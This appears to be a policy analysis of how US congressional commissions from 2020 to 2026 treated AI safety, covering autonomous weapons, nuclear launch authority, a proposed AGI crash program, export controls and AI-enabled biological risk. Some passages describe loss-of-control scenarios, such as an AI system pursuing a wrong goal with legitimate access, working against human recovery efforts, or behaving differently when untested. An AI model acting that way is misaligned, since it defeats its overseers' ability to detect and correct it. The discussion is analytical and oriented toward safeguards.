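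That description slightly overstates NSCAI's role, because the commission could only advise the government. The passage is still notable because a commission that Congress had created to advance AI for national defense told Congress, 20 months before ChatGPT's release, that the most advanced AI might be dangerous.

The commission does not seem to have followed this with a specific recommendation. It put its formal recommendations in the 16 chapters, and the section with the AGI passage has no Blueprint for Action. The executive summary's list of actions does not include alignment research. The closest items in chapter 7 are research on robustness and interpretability, which the commission justified by the needs of current systems. The call on page 36 therefore appears to be addressed to the government as a whole. A legislator who agreed with it would have had to work out which agency should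 do the research and what it should cost, although the commission had supplied a figure for chips.

It isn't clear why the commission added the call. Outside specialists had raised the subject the previous fall. *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Future of Life Institute and Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, 2020) listed "misalignment between AI objective functions and human goals" among the possible causes of failures in power grids and nuclear command systems. But Horvitz's group had already written about badly specified objectives in July, so the idea could easily have come from inside the commission.

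### Autonomous weapons and nuclear launch

The advice on military escalation is much more concrete. In its 2019 interim report, the commission had put off taking a position on lethal autonomous weapons because it wanted to hear different sides first. The three safety groups urged it to publish its findings even if the commissioners could not agree. The groups also wanted a presidential order on these weapons, with the State Department assessing the effects of possible international rules, including a ban.

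In chapter 4 of its March 2021 report, NSCAI concluded that autonomous weapons can comply with the laws of war if they are properly designed and tested and a human authorizes their use. It trusted the Pentagon's existing procedures to ensure this. It saw little evidence that rival states had equally rigorous procedures, and it opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons.

The commission considered a weapon's use to be authorized by a human if a commander had approved the attack on a target or group of targets. The weapon could then carry out the remaining steps without a person approving each one. How often it would need fresh approval would depend on the setting. A weapon that spends a long time in a city, where conditions change quickly, may need it more often than one under the sea. The commission argued that a stricter rule could backfire by encouraging commanders to use cruder, unguided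 weapons. Better AI might also reduce the misidentification of targets, which led to about half of the civilian casualty incidents that US forces caused in Afghanistan, according to a study the commission cited.

Just Security, a site on national security law, argued that the commission should have looked harder at the danger to civilians. The user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target, so an unpredictable weapon puts nearby civilians at risk even if a commander approved the attack. The commission answered that testing makes such weapons predictable enough and that a human stays accountable. Its answer on testing is the weaker of the two, because in chapter 7 the commissioners described AI as brittle and called for an entirely new kind of testing.

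The commission gave three reasons for opposing a ban on autonomous weapons. States had discussed such weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. Nobody could verify compliance without reading the code inside another country's weapons, which no military would allow. And Russia and China would probably sign and then cheat, so the ban would restrain only countries that keep their word. Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* contrasts this position with the view of human rights and arms control advocates, who doubt that fully autonomous weapons can be trusted to follow the laws of war. Even if the advocates are right, the commission's point about verification is hard to answer.

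The commission rejected a ban but still thought that the unchecked spread of these weapons could start or widen a war. A system might malfunction, or two countries' systems might interact in untested ways. People or machines might misread a signal, and faster combat would leave less time to correct the mistake. The commission made five recommendations in response and included the details in the chapter itself because of the subject's importance.

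The NSCAI's best-known recommendation on AI safety concerns nuclear weapons. US policy already required the president's explicit authorization to use them. The commission wanted the United States to declare publicly that only humans can authorize their use, include the declaration in the Pentagon's next Nuclear Posture Review, and press Russia and China to make the same commitment. AI could still help with tasks such as detecting a launch.

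The commission admitted that nobody could verify promises to avoid automated launch but expected them to help anyway. It called the situation a "classic prisoner's dilemma", but it described what game theorists call an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other side does, so a promise that no one can check is worth very little. In the situation the commission described, each country would rather avoid automated launch if it believes the others are avoiding it too, so a public promise can help by making restraint easier to believe in.

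Whether the nuclear powers are in an assurance game depends on why a leader might want to automate nuclear launches. Russia reportedly once installed a "dead hand" system to automate launch authorization, and the commission acknowledged in a note that some leaders might trust machines more than people to carry out an order. A promise from Washington not to automate launches would do little to change those leaders' minds. But the United States would give up almost nothing by making it, which also explains how the commission could dismiss Russian and Chinese signatures on a weapons ban and still seek them on this promise.

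The commission also recommended talks on how AI could make a crisis worse. The United States already had a suitable forum with Russia, the Strategic Security Dialogue. China had resisted creating one for nearly a decade, but Chinese experts had recently joined several unofficial discussions about the safety of military AI, which the commission saw as an opportunity. The talks could lead to an agreement on how autonomous ships and aircraft should behave near each other, modeled on the 1972 agreement that reduced dangerous encounters between US and Soviet ships. Countries could also build "automated escalation tripwires" into their systems, which would prevent automatic escalation in certain scenarios unless a human intervened.

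The other three recommendations were to write standards with allies, to develop ways of verifying future arms control agreements, and to make advanced autonomous weapons harder for unauthorized people to use. For verification, the commission suggested that weapons could keep tamper-proof records of their actions, which foreign inspectors could spot-check. It was willing to share technology for preventing unauthorized use with Russia and China, as the United States had once shared the locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without permission. The phrase "loss of control" appears here, but the commission's main worry was that unauthorized people would obtain a weapon or that someone would reprogram it.

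Chapter 4 is the clearest case in which the commission proposed working with rivals on safety. The final report largely matches the three safety groups' request for diplomacy with countries that are not US allies, but not their request for a study of a possible ban.

### Biosecurity

The commission's executive summary has one sentence on defense against biological threats, at the end of a paragraph about disinformation, cyberattacks and data theft: "biosecurity must become a top-tier priority in national security policy." The second half of the summary mentions biotechnology again, as one of the industries in which the United States should lead.

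The subject had received more attention during the pandemic. In 2020 the commission published a series of white papers on COVID-19, on topics including privacy in health apps and the use of AI to track disease. The third paper included a warning about an even worse threat from "a pathogen engineered for lethality and deployed as a weapon". The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Future of Life Institute and Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence praised this work in their comment but pointed out that epidemics were missing from the commission's 2019 reports. They asked the commission to make pandemic preparedness part of its main work.

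The sentence in the executive summary partly meets that request, but it is about the priority of biosecurity in general and doesn't mention the possibility that an AI model could help someone design a pathogen. Congress left that subject to its later commission on biotechnology.

### Critics of the race

Most critics in 2021 reacted more to the report's framing than to its individual recommendations. Schmidt and Work had written in their letter that "we must win the AI competition" with China. Internet Governance Project's *The Narrative* (2021) compares this with the earlier panic over 5G wireless networks, when Americans were also told they were losing a race to China. That claim helped to justify industrial policy and sanctions on the Chinese manufacturer Huawei. The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* notes that the national press barely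 covered the report, while senior officials of both parties, who already believed in a long struggle with China, read it with admiration.

The comparison with 5G is a reason to check the commission's claims about China, but it doesn't show that they were wrong. The criticism also applies less to the safety advice than to the spending requests. If China had been ten years behind, the case for $40 billion in research money would have been weaker, but there would have been just as much reason to test a weapon before using it, and more time to do so.

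In a Vox newsletter that March, Kelsey Piper (2021) wanted more "collaborative global work that aims at succeeding for the sake of all humans". The report contains some of this. Schmidt and Work were willing to "race together with partners" toward goals such as new vaccines, and the commission devoted part of chapter 9 to finding areas for international cooperation. But its intended partners were mainly other democracies. The safety work it proposed with China aimed to avoid an accidental war, and it offered no comparable plan for the two countries to cooperate on making advanced AI safe.

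Ben Winters of EPIC criticized the commission for favoring the deployment of AI over constraints on it, which is the criticism that bears most directly on safety. He is right about the overall direction of the advice. The commission set a 2025 deadline for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready", but it set no test that AI had to pass before they could adopt it. It did recommend audits, reviews of high-risk systems and a right of appeal, which would constrain how agencies use AI once they have decided to adopt it.

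## Evidence from the text of the US-China commission's reports, 2024 to 2026

In November 2024, the USCC's first recommendation was that Congress set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The Manhattan Project was the secret crash program that developed the first nuclear bomb (The Washington Times, 2024). Unlike NSCAI, the USCC did not pair its interest in AGI with a call for research on aligning it.

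The AGI proposal was unusual for a body whose members mostly come from trade, defense and China policy. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, counted 32 recommendations in the report, only six of them about competition in emerging technology. The trade proposals were more typical, such as ending the duty exemption for Chinese parcels worth less than $800 and repealing China's permanent normal trade status. In Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered*, the policy analyst Dean Ball wrote that the AGI item made every AI policy researcher's phone light up at once, but that little else in the long report had caught his attention.

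### The AGI program

The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", which would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task" (it presumably meant "surpass"). The definition in the early version of the fiscal 2026 NDAA covered only most cognitive tasks, but the commission wanted a system that beats the best human at all of them, including hacking, persuasion and the design of better AI. Many researchers would call that superintelligence. It is the kind of system that people would find hardest to correct or stop.

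The commission asked Congress for two specific actions. One was to give the executive branch broad authority and funding to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. Congress usually funds agencies a year at a time, so they can't easily commit to buying from a company for several years. A large data center costs billions of dollars and takes years to pay off, so a long government contract makes it much easier to finance.

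The other was to have the secretary of defense give a "DX rating" to projects across the AI industry. eWeek's *Bipartisan Report Recommends Manhattan Project Approach to Develop Advanced AI Systems* identifies this as a rating under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, the rules that let the government move its orders to the front of a supplier's queue. DX is the higher of the system's two ratings. If an AI data center with a DX rating and a city's power company both needed transformers from a factory that couldn't supply both on time, the factory would have to serve the data center first.

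The commission named no budget, lead agency or deadline. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters, in a story that ThePrint carried, that energy was a significant bottleneck for training large models and that faster permits for data centers might be one way for government and industry to work together. OpenAI had published its own blueprint a week earlier, also asking for more government funding.

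The commission's plan resembles the Manhattan Project less than the comparison suggests. In the 1940s the government owned the plants, directed the scientists and kept the results secret. The commission's two actions would have given private companies funding and priority, and those companies would presumably have kept ownership of their models. This matters for safety because a government that runs a laboratory can order it to stop a dangerous training run, while a customer can do little more than stop paying unless its contract gives it stronger powers.

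### The evidence for a race

A crash program makes the most sense if a rival is already running one. Helberg, who also advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the US military, told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely argued that month, with some justification, that the commission had offered little support for this claim.

The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the commission as calling the United States and China "neck and neck", with the leader depending on the technology. But that judgment covers a range of critical and emerging technologies, and a country can keep level in many of them without trying to build AGI. Better evidence that China is trying to build it would have been a government program with AGI as its stated aim, or a large share of the country's scarce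 advanced chips going to such a program.

Michael Kuiken, a commissioner, explained in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that the commission usually holds six hearings a year, each co-chaired by a Republican and a Democrat, and then publishes its report. This process is a good way to get members of both parties to agree, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone at the hearings knew what Chinese laboratories were aiming for.

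There was some evidence from companies. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, had said openly that AGI was the goal. In January 2025, two months after the commission reported, DeepSeek released a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best public one, which made the commission's warning look more prescient. The release showed that a Chinese company was close behind the American leaders, but not that the Chinese state was funding a race. The commission's case for a state program in the United States depended heavily on the idea of a contest between states.

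The history of the original Manhattan Project should have made the commissioners more careful here. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By late 1944, Allied investigators had learned that Germany was far from building a weapon, but the American program continued.

### Objections and replies

Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, responded to the commission that "an AGI race is a suicide race". Under the commission's own definition, he argued, AGI would outperform people at every kind of thinking, including AI research, so it could improve itself quickly. He argued that nobody knows how to control such a system or give it reliably good goals, so the first country to build it would be the first to lose control and would gain little from winning the race.

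Critics noted that none of the commission's 32 recommendations dealt with AI safety, alignment or the evaluation of advanced models. The only danger raised in the AGI recommendation is that China might build AGI first. Whether the commission was right to urge speed depends on whether the winner of the race could control what it built. Being first could be worth a great deal if control is easy, but if it is hard, hurrying uses up the time researchers would need to solve it. The commission gave Congress no reason to expect control to be easy.

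This omission was strange because the Manhattan Project, which the commission wanted to copy, had studied its own risks. Before the first nuclear test, its physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and concluded that it could not. The commission could easily have added a sentence asking for similar work on AGI.

A serious argument for the recommendation is that a national program would be safer than the alternative. If AGI is coming anyway, a single program with a comfortable lead could slow down near the end and test its systems properly, while several companies racing one another could not. It could also protect its models better from theft. The commission's two actions don't fit this argument very well, because they would have sped up the leading companies together without requiring them to merge their efforts, share safety results or pause at any point.

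Even a well-run program would face the risk of sabotage by rivals, which Eric Schmidt and his coauthors raised in March 2025. The program would certainly be hard to hide, because it would need enormous data centers and a great deal of electricity. Schmidt raised this objection even though he had spent years telling Congress that it had to win the AI competition with China.

Helberg told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit a period of rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power, and that AGI would transform military capabilities. Both claims could be true and Tegmark's objection would still stand, because it is about whether the country would control the technology.

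The political mood favored Helberg's side. Kuiken and the commission's vice chair, Randall Schriver, discussed the proposal in February 2025 for Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). The article described a broad desire in both parties to outcompete China and said that neither Congress nor the Trump administration intended to regulate the AI industry much.

### What happened to the proposal

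Congress has not created the program. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted in *Repealing PNTR, Eliminating De Minimis Among China Commission Recommendations* that the commission's recommendations are often not acted upon, though it thought the incoming Trump administration might take up some of those on trade. In the comments on *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024), a post on a forum popular with AI safety researchers, someone asked how often the government carries out such advice. The reply pointed to a prediction market on the question with hardly any trading.

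Several later projects resemble what the commission recommended, but the resemblance doesn't by itself show that the commission influenced them. The clearest example is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but it doesn't mention the commission or make AGI a stated goal. It puts the Department of Energy in charge of using AI and federal scientific data to speed up research in fields such as energy and materials.

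Stargate, which OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced at the White House in January 2025, is closer to the commission's proposal in substance. The companies planned to invest up to $500 billion in AI data centers in the United States, and OpenAI has long said it wants to build AGI. But the money was private, so the project didn't need funding from Congress. The companies had also been planning large data centers well before the commission reported.

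The AGI committee in the fiscal 2026 NDAA is the closest thing in law to the AGI program the commission recommended, but its job is to plan for AGI rather than build it. The law gives the committee no money for contracts with AI companies, and the Defense Department does not appear to have given the AI industry a DX rating.

A shared metaphor is weak evidence of influence, since politicians have compared all sorts of projects to the Manhattan Project for decades. A bill with wording copied from the commission, or a sponsor who credited the commission, would be stronger evidence. Similarly, a policy that matches a recommendation may not have resulted from it. The Trump administration ended the duty exemption for small Chinese parcels in 2025, as the commission had recommended, but the Biden administration had already moved to restrict it before the 2024 report came out.

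People can carry advice into government even when Congress ignores it. Helberg joined the Trump administration as an under secretary of state in 2025, but his best-known work there has been on securing AI supply chains with allied countries, which is closer to the commission's usual concerns than to a crash program for AGI.

### Quantum computing, export controls and open models

A year after the AGI proposal, the commission focused mostly on other subjects. All 12 commissioners voted for USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025), and they chose ten of its 28 recommendations as the most important. None of the report's 12 chapters has AI in its title. The commission held six hearings with 50 witnesses that year, on subjects such as Chinese manufacturing, space and energy, but no hearing had AI as its main theme. In the report's introduction, the commissioners grouped AI with quantum computing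 as "over-the-horizon technologies" that could strengthen China's military and intelligence services.

The major national initiative the commission proposed this time was for quantum computing. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) quotes the commission's claim that whoever leads in quantum technology "will control the encryption of the digital economy" and make breakthroughs in materials, energy and medicine. The commission mentioned AI in parentheses in the same sentence.

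In the first item of USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025), the commission recommended that Congress consider merging several offices that enforce export controls and sanctions, including the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security and the Treasury Department's sanctions office. The proposal is relevant to AI because the Bureau of Industry and Security runs the controls on advanced AI chips. The commission cited China's "systematic and persistent evasion" of the rules as the reason for the merger.

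Export controls can serve safety as well as competition. If they keep a rival further behind, the leading country has more time to test its systems before it feels pressure to release them. Good chip tracking would also make it easier for a government to verify a future agreement on limiting AI. But the commission argued for enforcement on competitive grounds, and a lead helps safety only if the leading country uses the extra time for safety work.

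The AGI program no longer led the list in 2025. This doesn't necessarily mean the commission withdrew it, because the commission takes up new subjects each year and doesn't usually repeat all its old advice. In March 2026, its staff still used the 2024 definition of AGI in a short glossary in USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a working paper on China's open AI models, meaning models that anyone can download and run.

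That paper's argument fits poorly with the case for a crash program. One of the two loops in its title takes place in Chinese factories, where companies use AI, collect data from its use that competitors don't have, and improve their systems with that data. Open models need less computing power to deploy effectively, so the loop depends less and less on the most advanced chips. The staff concluded that even successful limits on computing power for training might not stop China from gaining an advantage in its physical economy.

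If this is right, a large part of China's strategy is to spread good, cheap models through industry quickly, and a Manhattan Project for AGI would do little to counter that. The 2024 picture of China racing toward AGI would also look incomplete at best, although China is large enough to pursue both aims at once, and its leading laboratories may well be doing so.

Kuiken, by then the vice chair, told Reuters that there was "a bit of a deployment gap" between the two countries in embodied AI, meaning AI that controls robots and other machines, and that the gap was starting to compound. The News International's *China's open-source dominance threatens US AI lead*, which carried the interview, also reported that Western research organizations had warned about relying too heavily on Chinese open models because of security risks and a political bias toward the Chinese government's positions.

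These are safety problems in the broad sense. A company that builds its products on a model with a hidden flaw inherits the flaw, and nobody can recall an open model once thousands of people have copied it. American open models carry the same risks, but the commission's mandate gives it little reason to examine them.

In June 2026 the commission published a glossary of AI terms for Congress and the public, announced in USCC's *A Plain-English Guide to the AI Tech Stack* (2026). In July a delegation went to Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou, where DeepSeek and Alibaba, both major developers of open models, are based. The commissioners met Chinese officials, think tanks and businesses and discussed AI among other subjects, according to ChinaTechNews' *US congressional group plans annual visits to China after trade trip* (2026). Kuiken said they hoped to return at least once a year.

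### The 2026 recommendations

AI returned as a main subject in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's report of November 18, 2026. One of the two chapters in the part called "China's Technology Ambitions" covers the AI stack "from Wafer to Weights", and the other covers China's collection and use of data. The AI chapter is labeled "Part One", so the commission presumably plans to return to the subject.

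The commission made 30 recommendations and marked ten as key, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a Chinese-language news summary. The most interesting recommendation for AI safety covers Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public. The commission wanted these models to pass an independent security assessment before anyone in the United States could use them for critical infrastructure, national security or work with sensitive personal data. The authorization would expire after a set time. The commission also wanted companies to disclose more about where their models come from.

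This amounts to a license to use a model, which is a stronger measure than anything NSCAI proposed for commercial AI. The user would need an outside assessment of the model, could be refused authorization, and would have to reapply when an authorization expired. People who worry about catastrophic risk have wanted something similar for the most capable models for years. But the commission's version depends on the model's country of origin and its use, not its capability. Under the recommendation, a power company would need permission to schedule repairs with a modest Chinese model but not with a far more powerful American one.

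The assessment also has a limited purpose. The commission was concerned about data and cybersecurity, so an assessor would presumably look for ways a model could leak information or help an intruder. Some of that work could also uncover alignment problems, such as a model that behaves differently when there are no signs that it is being tested. But an assessor could certify a model as secure without examining what it would do with more autonomy.

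The recommendation on chips concerns only competition. The commission proposed amending the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 so that companies selling advanced AI chips to China would have to certify that the sale didn't take manufacturing or AI capacity that the United States needs. The certification would cover advanced wafers, high-bandwidth memory (fast memory that AI chips depend on) and the packaging that joins the two. Exporters would have to consider American supply but not what the buyer might do with the chips, which existing export controls partly address.

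The commission also proposed a "US data initiative" to coordinate how the federal government manages its data, under which people would have to opt in before anyone used their personal data. Data brokers would need consent to sell or share personal information, and even with consent they could not transfer sensitive data to people under the jurisdiction of China or another foreign adversary. These limits could make some misuse harder, for instance by denying a hostile government the personal details it would need for AI-written scams or blackmail.

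Of the safety measures one might have expected by late 2026, Radio Free Asia's summary mentions only evaluation, and only for Chinese models in designated uses. It doesn't mention loss of control, sharing reports of AI incidents or talks with China about AI risk. A short news story about 30 recommendations leaves a lot out, so the full list may well include a minor proposal on any of these. The summary also doesn't mention a second call for a Manhattan Project on AGI. A reporter would have been much less likely to leave that out of a story with AI in its headline, so the commission probably did not repeat the call.

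In September 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies gave the commissioners a reason to address loss of control. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for AI development to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. The timing may partly excuse the commission. Its 2025 report was current only to October 10 of that year, and if the 2026 report closed at a similar point, the commissioners had a few weeks at most to react. But they had been writing about AGI for two years by then, and the possibility of losing control of it was already well known.

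Talks with China were also a mainstream idea that autumn. On November 23, five days after the commission reported, the Brookings Institution held an online discussion, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), about how the two governments were moving forward with a formal AI dialogue and an emergency channel for communicating about incidents. Both arrangements fall within the subject that Congress created the commission to watch, since a channel that fails in an emergency, or that one side uses to mislead the other, would be a national security problem.

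## Evidence from the cyber, biotechnology and AI advisory bodies

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission was mainly concerned with disasters, nearly all of them caused by attacks. Cyberspace Solarium Commission (2020) begins with a short story narrated by a Senate aide working in emergency offices across the Potomac from a ruined Washington. The river is tinted red because hackers made the automated controls of water treatment plants release the wrong chemicals. Machines cause much of the damage in the story, but only because someone has attacked them.

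### Surviving an attack

*The Cyberspace Solarium Commission* (Congressional Research Service, 2020) reports that the commission found threats from hostile states such as Russia and China, from extremist groups and from criminals. The threats it lists do not include AI systems that do harm without an attacker.

In its own summary, *March 2020 CSC Report* (2020), the Cyberspace Solarium Commission describes a strategy of "layered cyber deterrence", which it developed after more than 300 interviews and several stress tests. The United States would encourage better behavior online, make attacks less rewarding by hardening its own networks, and retaliate against anyone who attacked anyway. The aim was to make major cyberattacks rarer and less damaging.

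The commission mostly treated AI as one of several emerging technologies that deserved steady federal research funding, and none of its 82 recommendations is mainly about making AI systems safe. Its later white papers covered the pandemic, the proposed national cyber director, the federal cyber workforce, supply chains and disinformation.

The commission's most relevant idea for AI safety is resilience, the ability to withstand an attack and recover quickly. For example, it recommended a "Continuity of the Economy" plan, in which government and industry would work out how to keep the most important parts of the economy running after a major cyberattack.

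Some of this preparation would also help with an AI accident. Suppose an electric utility uses an AI system to balance supply and demand on its grid. Staff who have practiced running the grid by hand can take over whether a hacker has seized the system or the system has made a bad mistake.

But resilience does not prevent the mistake, and many standard defenses are designed for attackers. Security software looks for signs of an intruder, such as a stolen password or an unfamiliar program. An AI system that pursues the wrong goal already has permission to use the controls, so there may be no intruder to find. Restoring the system from a backup removes a hacker's changes, but it would also bring back any flaw the system acquired in training. Threats of retaliation cannot deter a software error. A recovery plan depends on people regaining control at some point, which may not happen if a very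 capable system is working against them.

Nuclear weapons illustrate the difference. The Solarium Commission recommended that the Pentagon search its nuclear command systems for weaknesses that hackers could exploit. A year later, NSCAI called for a public commitment that only humans would authorize a launch. A fully automated launch system that hackers could not exploit would satisfy the first recommendation but violate the second.

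### What AI adds to biological risk

Biotechnology is a useful test case because its potential for catastrophic misuse is widely accepted. The Soviet Union ran an industrial bioweapons program during the Cold War, and most countries have joined the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons. If commissions neglect AI safety only because the danger seems speculative, a biotechnology commission should give misuse much more attention than AI commissions give safety.

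In January 2024, NSCEB staff published a series of papers on "AIxBio", their term for AI combined with biotechnology. *Risks of AIxBio* (2024), which the commission did not formally adopt, distinguishes two kinds of AI. Large language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, work with ordinary text. Biological design tools learn from data such as DNA sequences and protein structures, and can predict how a new design would behave. The staff considered what an amateur and an expert could each do with these tools and models.

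| User | Risk from a language model | Risk from a biological design tool |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Might wrongly believe they know enough to make a weapon | None of concern, because an amateur probably couldn't use the tool |
| Expert | None of concern | Could design a more harmful pathogen, or one that evades screening or detection |

The staff judged that language models did not yet significantly increase the risk of a bioweapon. Someone might learn from a model which mutation makes a virus spread faster, but published papers already contained that information. Putting the mutation into a virus also takes extensive hands-on training, which a model could not provide.

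The NSCEB staff also saw a small chance of an accident, in which a design tool that learned from incomplete or biased data could lead a well-meaning scientist to create something harmful. This reliability problem could be catastrophic, and it is the closest NSCEB came to describing a danger that originates in the AI itself. The staff did not discuss a system that pursues harmful goals of its own.

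Later developments have weakened the paper's reassurances. The staff described a chatbot that helps amateurs operate advanced design tools as "still far from a reality", though one company had already built a chatbot to control a set of such tools for its own employees. A later paper from the think tank CSIS, *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, predicts that the barriers to bioterrorism will fall faster as AI and biotechnology combine. The staff had also noted that nobody had shown whether AI-generated sequences could become working harmful agents. By September 2026, scientists had used AI to produce novel viruses. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, treats this as a reason to build several layers of defense before the technology advances further. A novel virus is not necessarily dangerous to people, and an amateur might still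 fail to make one, but the gap in the evidence that the staff pointed to has narrowed.

A companion paper, NSCEB's *Policy Options for AIxBio*, presented ideas the commission was considering, including a regular intelligence assessment of future risks from AI in biology (NSCEB, 2024). The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) was pleased that the options included oversight of AI models for biotechnology. It also praised the commission's interim report for making protection against misuse a pillar of the commission's future work.

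### The race with China

By April 2025 the emphasis had changed. None of the six pillars in NSCEB's *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025) is about misuse. The report covers protection against harm in the last section of its chapter "Out-Innovate Our Strategic Competitors". The commission's main recommendation was that the government spend at least $15 billion over five years to draw more private capital into biotechnology. It proposed a two-track strategy: "make America innovate faster, and slow China down."

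The commission said China had stolen technology in other industries, scaled up production and then cut off competitors, and it expected China to do the same in biotechnology. In an opening scenario, researchers in Shanghai discover a cure for cancer, and Beijing withholds it from Americans during a crisis over Taiwan.

The evidence of Chinese progress is stronger here than for the USCC's claim about a race to AGI. In 2010, Chinese researchers published 13% of the world's most highly cited papers on synthetic biology, and American researchers published 45%. By 2023, the Chinese share was 60% and the American share was 7%. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, but a change that large is hard to dismiss.

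The commission went well beyond this evidence when it predicted that if China reached biotechnology's "ChatGPT moment" first, "no matter how fast we run, we will never catch up". Its own analogy to military aviation suggests otherwise, since the United States had fallen behind in that field by World War I but recovered in time to benefit enormously in World War II. The prediction matters for safety because any delay for testing looks unacceptable if second place is permanent.

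The commission also described four futures that could follow if the United States failed to act, in which enemies field genetically enhanced soldiers, release microbes that eat away at bridges, spread diseases among crops and livestock, or cut off the supply of medicines. None of the four is a human pandemic, although the commission raised the danger of engineered pathogens elsewhere in the report. It also wanted to work with other countries on biosafety, "including China where prudent", which is more cooperation than one would expect from its language about the race.

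Outside supporters first noticed the economic agenda. The Federation of American Scientists, which Manhattan Project veterans founded to warn about nuclear weapons, endorsed all 49 recommendations. Its *Position on National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Final Report* (2025) describes them as ways to foster the biotechnology sector's growth.

### Gene synthesis and a new safety agency

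NSCEB's main safety recommendation was that Congress direct the executive branch to advance "safe, secure, and responsible" biotechnology. It suggested a new body in the Department of Commerce to take over work that many agencies share. NSCEB's *Protect Against the Harms of Biotechnology* describes how this body would look for emerging risks, fund safety research, promote good practice, enforce the rules and work with other countries. It would also license the laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens and let scientists report problems without being blamed for them.

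One of its first tasks would be to enforce gene synthesis screening. A scientist who needs a piece of DNA can send its sequence to a company, which makes the physical molecule. A company that screens its orders compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and checks who the customer is. This is a good point to stop misuse, because a digital design can't infect anyone until somebody makes it. But as of February 2025 the federal standards were voluntary, and the government had taken 13 years to update its guidance.

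AI makes screening harder because a design tool might produce a sequence that works like a known toxin but differs enough from it to pass a comparison with the list. The commission acknowledged that lists work badly for poorly understood risks, and wanted the new body to fund machine learning that could judge how worrying an unfamiliar sequence is. The commission did not say how well such software would have to work before companies could rely on it.

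According to the commission, the industry wanted enforceable rules. This makes sense, since a company that screens carefully bears costs that a careless competitor avoids. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) lists industry support, security concerns in both parties and several biosecurity incidents among the reasons screening gained political momentum. But Hopkins warns of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules for their own benefit. By 2026 the government had designed a screening policy for federally funded science. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* notes that covering everyone else would take an act of Congress.

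The commission's view of AI regulation appears in a passage about moratoriums. It recalled that industry leaders had called for a pause on large AI experiments after ChatGPT's release, and that the government then took a year to create an AI Safety Institute. It concluded that biotechnology needs good oversight in advance, so that innovators never have to "hit the brakes unexpectedly". This is sensible, but the commission's other example, the pause that genetic engineers imposed on themselves in the 1970s, seems to have been worth the delay. By the commission's own account, they used the time to work with the government on safety and ethical oversight.

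### Biological data and the missing model tests

The commission was much more specific about giving AI better data. It wanted the Department of Energy to build a "Web of Biological Data", a single place for researchers to find data from many sources. NIST would write standards to make the data usable for training AI models. The Interior Department would sequence organisms, first in five national parks and later on other public lands. The National Science Foundation would set up a network of cloud labs, which are automated laboratories that scientists control remotely. The four projects would cost about $2 billion over five years.

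These projects could speed up medicine and agriculture, but better data also improves design tools for people who would misuse them. The commission wanted each dataset's security to match its sensitivity, but its examples of sensitive data were mostly about privacy and trade secrets. It defined "sensitive biological data" as data that could identify a person or group. That definition covers a patient's genome but not a dataset that links mutations in a virus to how easily it spreads, which would be far more useful for designing a pathogen. The commission left most access decisions to case-by-case judgment, so whoever ran the database could still restrict such data.

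Cloud labs raise a similar problem. In 2024, NSCEB's staff found it reassuring that making a weapon requires hands-on laboratory skill, but a cloud lab does the hands-on work for its customers. The recommendation to build more cloud labs covers plans, grants and new facilities, but does not mention screening customers or their experiments.

None of the 49 recommendations is specifically about evaluating AI models. The new body in the Commerce Department would test "equipment and advanced tools" for weaknesses, which could include a design tool or a chatbot. But the recommendation would not require a developer to submit a model for testing, or to withhold one that could help make a pathogen. Most of the oversight of AI models that the Johns Hopkins experts welcomed in 2024 was missing a year later.

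The reason is unclear. A new administration that disliked AI regulation had taken office in January 2025, and a commission with four sitting legislators may have preferred proposals that could pass. The commissioners may also have accepted the staff's judgment that language models added little risk.

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a private group hosted by the Atlantic Council and not created by Congress, went further the following year. It held a meeting on AI and biological threats in June 2026. *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) then added AI to the commission's list of technology priorities and called for investment in model evaluation, safeguards and screening that adapts to new threats. The commission had another year of AI progress to react to, so the comparison is a little unfair to NSCEB. But its subject was also defense against biological threats,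 so it had no industry to promote.

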